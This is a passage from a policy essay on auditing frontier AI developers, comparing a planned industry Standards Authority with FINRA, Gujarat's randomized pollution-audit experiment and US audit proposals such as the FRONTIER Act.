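A clearing house gains less from these techniques. Suppose A has 500 jailbreaks and B has an unreleased model. Both companies could learn from an enclave that 37 of the jailbreaks work on the model, without B seeing the prompts or A seeing the model. B would then know that A's findings were worth having, which it usually can't know before it sees them. But B can't repair the flaws until its engineers read the 37 prompts, and no enclave can control what the engineers do with the prompts afterwards, so A still needs a restriction on their use and somebody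 to enforce it.

Gekker and colleagues list projects that could help before a central body exists, including private ways to share information about incidents. They think a dedicated organization could be far more effective than separate projects.

Cryptography and secure hardware change the third party's vouching role least, because a program has nothing to lose if it is wrong. Intel does have something to lose when it vouches for its chips, since customers would stop paying for enclaves that didn't work, but it vouches only for the chips. Its certificate doesn't show whether the staff of a developer that wants to join a pool will keep the other members' findings confidential.

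## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the problem of who pays the certifier

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a body that would set safety standards for frontier developers and decide who is qualified to audit them. They modeled it on the organization that polices American stockbrokers, but so far they have left out most of what gives that organization its power. Developers would probably pay their own auditors. A field experiment with polluting factories in India suggests that auditors report much more honestly when the firms they audit neither choose nor pay them. None of the current American plans for auditing AI developers clearly meets that condition.

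### What the three companies are planning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a standards body even before Amodei's September call for developers to coordinate, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). On September 24 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

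A Chinese summary of the same story, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists what the Authority would do:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out what developers must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made
- accredit auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that the Center had enough resources.

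The incident rules could matter most for the exchange of safety information. If every developer had to report the same kinds of incident in the same format, their reports would be comparable, and an auditor could check whether a developer had left out any incidents. It is unclear whether developers would report to the Authority, to each other or to the public.

The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but 李 says the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Gold (2026) writes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the companies' idea too. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

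Neither the companies nor any major news outlet had announced a launch by early December. One news aggregator has claimed that the Authority already exists, but that claim is unconfirmed.

The search for leaders shows how hard it will be to find people who are both expert and independent. The working group discussed several well-known outsiders for the top jobs, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, though it had not approached everyone on its list. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. METR would presumably want the Authority's accreditation, and OpenAI would have to follow its standards. Either adviser could step aside from decisions about their own organization, but in such a small field they might have to do so often.

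### What FINRA has that the Authority lacks

The model for the Authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms pay for. It writes rules for brokers, inspects them and punishes those who break the rules. Three things make this work:

- **Compulsory membership.** Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join.
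- **Discipline.** FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar individuals from the industry.
- **Government supervision.** The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA and can overturn its penalties.

These powers depend on each other. Brokers fear expulsion because an expelled firm must stop dealing with the public. Members might use this power against competitors, so the SEC reviews how FINRA uses it. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

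| | FINRA | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law | Rules undecided, and no law requires anyone to join |
| Discipline | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Government supervision | SEC | None |

The Authority therefore lacks compulsory membership and government supervision, and may lack disciplinary powers. An expelled developer could keep selling its models. It would lose only the benefits of membership, which might be very small unless customers, insurers or government buyers required membership.

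Two months earlier, leaders of all three companies had publicly favoured something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could block a release. Altman wanted an American-led international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries. Hassabis proposed the body based on FINRA. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* explains that it would have had Washington's backing and a board with a majority of independent members. Developers would at first have volunteered their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have had to pass them before it could be sold in the United States.

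Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, reasonably prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. A president could use such a regulator to favour some companies over others. The restrictions on Claude Fable 5 in June had already shown how abruptly the government could make a company withdraw a model. But a body free of government control is still not independent if the companies it judges control it.

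Copying FINRA wouldn't guarantee good inspections either. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage regularly for almost two decades without discovering his fraud, which the SEC also missed. FINRA said that the fraud was in a part of his business outside its authority. An AI auditor whose job is defined too narrowly could miss problems for the same reason.

### Why a certifier may be lax

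Companies usually pay their own auditors. If an auditor gives an unfavorable report, the company can hire another one next year, and other companies may avoid that auditor too. If the report is falsely favorable, the people who rely on it, who don't pay the auditor, may not find out for years. Even without taking a bribe, an auditor can respond to these incentives by asking fewer questions or giving its client the benefit of the doubt.

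A developer that chooses among auditors can get a misleading result even when all of them are honest. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five honest auditors has a 10 percent chance of passing it by mistake, independently of the others. The model has a 10 percent chance of passing if the developer must accept one auditor chosen at random, but a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) if the developer can consult all five and publish only a favourable report.

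A single certifier would remove this opportunity but create another problem. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri modelled a monopoly certifier that learns exactly how good each product is, never lies, and decides in advance how much to tell buyers. He found that the certifier may profit most by revealing only that a product has met a minimum standard.

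An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an AI model's value to a customer is equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50, and only the developer knows the value. A model with a negative value does more harm than good. Customers pay what they expect a model to be worth, and they won't buy an uncertified one because it is harmful on average.

If the certifier publishes each model's exact value, a developer pays for certification only if its model is worth more than the fee. The most profitable fee is 25, which a quarter of developers pay, so the certifier earns 6.25 per developer in the market.

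Now suppose the certifier says only that a model is worth more than zero. Certified models are worth 25 on average, so customers will pay 25 for any of them. Half of all developers will therefore pay a fee just under 25, and the certifier earns almost 12.5 per developer, twice as much as before. The vague certificate is more profitable because developers of mediocre models will pay to be grouped with better ones. It still keeps harmful models off the market, but a developer gains nothing by making its model any safer than the minimum.

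Lizzeri also found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, but his model assumes that buyers care about the quality the certifier measures. A company that buys an AI model to write software cares whether the code works, and may care much less whether strangers could use the same model to design a weapon. Such customers will not reward a certifier for a more informative safety report, so competition may lead to less disclosure here than in his model.

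The Authority would be close to a monopoly if every auditor needed its accreditation. It might not try to maximize profit, but its founders would still have reason to prefer a pass mark they could all meet. Rivals and customers would learn more from published graded results for each test than from a pass or fail alone.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had a system of environmental audits much like ordinary company audits. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditor sent its readings to the state regulator.

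The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the regulator's help. They describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random and changed their audits in three ways:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
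2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so the fee did not depend on pleasing the plant.
3. They sent independent engineers to some of the plants soon afterwards to repeat the measurements, a procedure called back-checking.

In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other plants kept the old system. The researchers took their own measurements there too, to see how truthfully the ordinary auditors reported.

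Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 percent actually did. Many reported readings fell just under the limit, which suggests that the auditors hadn't really measured them. Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying with the law.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. At least part of the improvement therefore came from changing auditors' incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

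Plants also cut their emissions by a moderate 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. This is the more important result, because honest reports are of little use if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so plants had good reason to clean up once they could no longer buy favourable reports. AI developers might react less to an honest audit if no regulator could act on its findings.

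The researchers introduced the three main changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A reformer who copies only the cheapest one may not get the same results.

Back-checks would also be harder to carry out on AI developers, and would work best on specific test results and records. A second team could run the same set of jailbreaks on the same version of a model and compare the scores, just as an engineer can put another probe in the same chimney. But an auditor's opinion that a company's plans are good enough to prevent a catastrophe is as hard to check as an Argentine bank's rating of a borrower.

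Random assignment would be difficult for a different reason. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, but few organizations can judge whether a frontier model is likely to deceive its testers, and they specialize in different risks. A central body could choose at random among those qualified for a particular job, and let a developer reject one candidate if it feared a conflict of interest. Even a random choice between two candidates would make it harder for the developer to pick a favourite.

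### Who would choose, pay and check AI auditors

Under the White House accord of September 29, developers keep most of the control that factories had in Gujarat. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed voluntarily. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the results.

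The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's promise to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator". That clause does not define "independent". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, as Anthropic did when it named a business partner as its first embedded evaluator. A company that broke its promise would face no legal penalty. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

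Having a board committee hire the auditor is still better than letting the safety team choose who audits its work. If an independent committee chose the auditor and received its report first, executives would find it harder to hide bad findings. But directors represent shareholders, and most of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who own no shares.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Tam notes in *United States* that a state law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits from 2028. These are compliance audits, which check whether a developer has followed its own safety plan but not necessarily whether the plan is any good. Companies normally choose and pay their own compliance auditors, so unless Illinois arranges something different, auditors there will have much the same incentives as those in Gujarat under the old system. A false report could at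 least have legal consequences, which the accord does not provide for.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced on July 23, has the most detailed rules. BillTrack50 describes two levels. "Large" frontier developers would need an annual independent audit to show that they had followed their published safety plans. "Very large" ones would also face continuing assessment by licensed "independent verification organizations", which would judge whether the plans were adequate to control catastrophic risks. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, the revenue thresholds are $50 million and $5 billion. PolicyRisk also reports that a Commerce Department official would license the verifiers and apply conflict-of-interest rules, while Congress's Government Accountability Office would monitor whether there were enough verifiers.

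| Plan | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | The developer's board committee |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Possibly the state |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably the developer, from a licensed list for assessments of the largest firms | Probably the developer | The Commerce Department, for licensed verifiers |
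| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Independent engineers |

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this kind of licensed verification, praises the bill for creating a competitive market. Verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law, and the government could revoke a licence if a verifier's work did not "hold up in the field". Competition should encourage better methods, but developers that need only a pass would also have reason to look for the easiest verifier. The bill's single standard, "adequate mitigation" of catastrophic risk, seems much like the minimum in Lizzeri's model.

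The threat to revoke licences will deter lax verifiers only if the government can detect bad work before a disaster. Suppose a verifier can keep a client worth 30 by passing a dangerous model, but would lose a licence worth 300 if caught. If a repeat test would expose half of all false passes, the government would need to recheck at least one report in five for the verifier's expected loss to match its gain (0.2 × 0.5 × 300 = 30). If the government waited for models to cause catastrophes, it would probably catch far fewer false passes.

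Congress could add the rest of the Gujarat system without replacing the bill's licences. Developers could pay a levy into a central fund, and the Commerce Department could assign each developer a licensed verifier for a fixed number of years. Verifiers could still compete to get on the list and stay on it.

The bill seems unlikely to become law soon. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible vote on a combined package in December. In late November, Tam still listed federal audit requirements as proposals. If Congress did pass the bill, federal rules would replace the Illinois frontier law, according to Trahan's office. Illinois's audits might then never begin.

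Some developers want compulsory audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports OpenAI's support for the bill's outside reviews, although the company has not endorsed the whole bill. On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legislation on testing, audits and embedded evaluators. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants government agencies or licensed third parties to run the tests. He argues that voluntary promises are not enough, because one company that breaks its word can endanger the public. Reliance on such promises is also the main weakness of the Authority that Anthropic is helping to plan.

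### Would incumbents set the terms for their rivals?

Some people in the industry worry that the Authority would become a barrier to entry. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably fall outside its first round of assessments. Their models could come under its standards later if they passed a capability threshold, which the Authority itself would set. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore write the rules before their rivals joined and then expect them to comply, much as some merchant guilds used their privileges to limit competition.

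The founders would not need to intend this. They mostly sell access to models that run on computers they control, so they might think it obvious that a developer should be able to monitor users and withdraw a dangerous model. No developer can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a rule requiring both abilities would exclude open-weight models. The rule might be right, since open release can make dangerous capabilities impossible to take back, but the founders' competitors would have good reason to want somebody else to decide.

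David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's proposed legislation. In *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, he calls it "regulatory capture" and says that large developers can absorb the fixed costs while companies with many small custom models can't. His point about fixed costs holds if every company has to buy the same audit. A $5 million audit would cost 10 percent of yearly revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion.

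Exempting small developers answers much of this. Hassabis would have left out start-ups and academic systems, and the FRONTIER Act's revenue thresholds would spare most companies. The bill also limits "frontier models" to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but that total includes both the original training run and later changes a developer makes to an existing model (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A start-up that slightly adapted a huge open-weight model could arguably have a frontier model of its own, so the revenue threshold would be important protection for it.

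However, the exemptions could cover dangerous models. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If a small company's model could help somebody build a weapon, the company's low revenue would not reduce the danger. Basing the rules on what a model can do, rather than on the developer's size, would deal with this better, but a small company might then have to pay for expensive tests just to prove that it was exempt.

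A central fund would reduce this conflict. If every developer paid 0.01 percent of its revenue, the company that earns $50 million would pay $5,000, while the larger one would still pay $5 million. FINRA already bases part of its fees on members' income. The fund would also stop auditors from depending on the companies they audit. This reform made Gujarat's auditors more honest, and here it could also make audits affordable for new entrants.

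Certification can also help new developers. A bank may trust a famous developer without seeing an audit but refuse to use a model from a company it has never heard of. A respected certificate could persuade the bank to try the newcomer's model, if the newcomer can take the same test as everyone else.

The companies that object have interests too. Meta competes with the Authority's founders, and Nvidia sells more chips when AI develops quickly. Both signed the White House accord, which commits them to much less. Their objection may still be right, but it is worth asking whether they would accept a body that its founders did not control. Hassabis' proposal included an independent majority and seats for open-source representatives. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, goes further and argues that government should ultimately set the standards, with expert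 advice from developers. Either arrangement would make it harder for incumbents to write rules for their own benefit, and government authority could also bind developers that refused to join.
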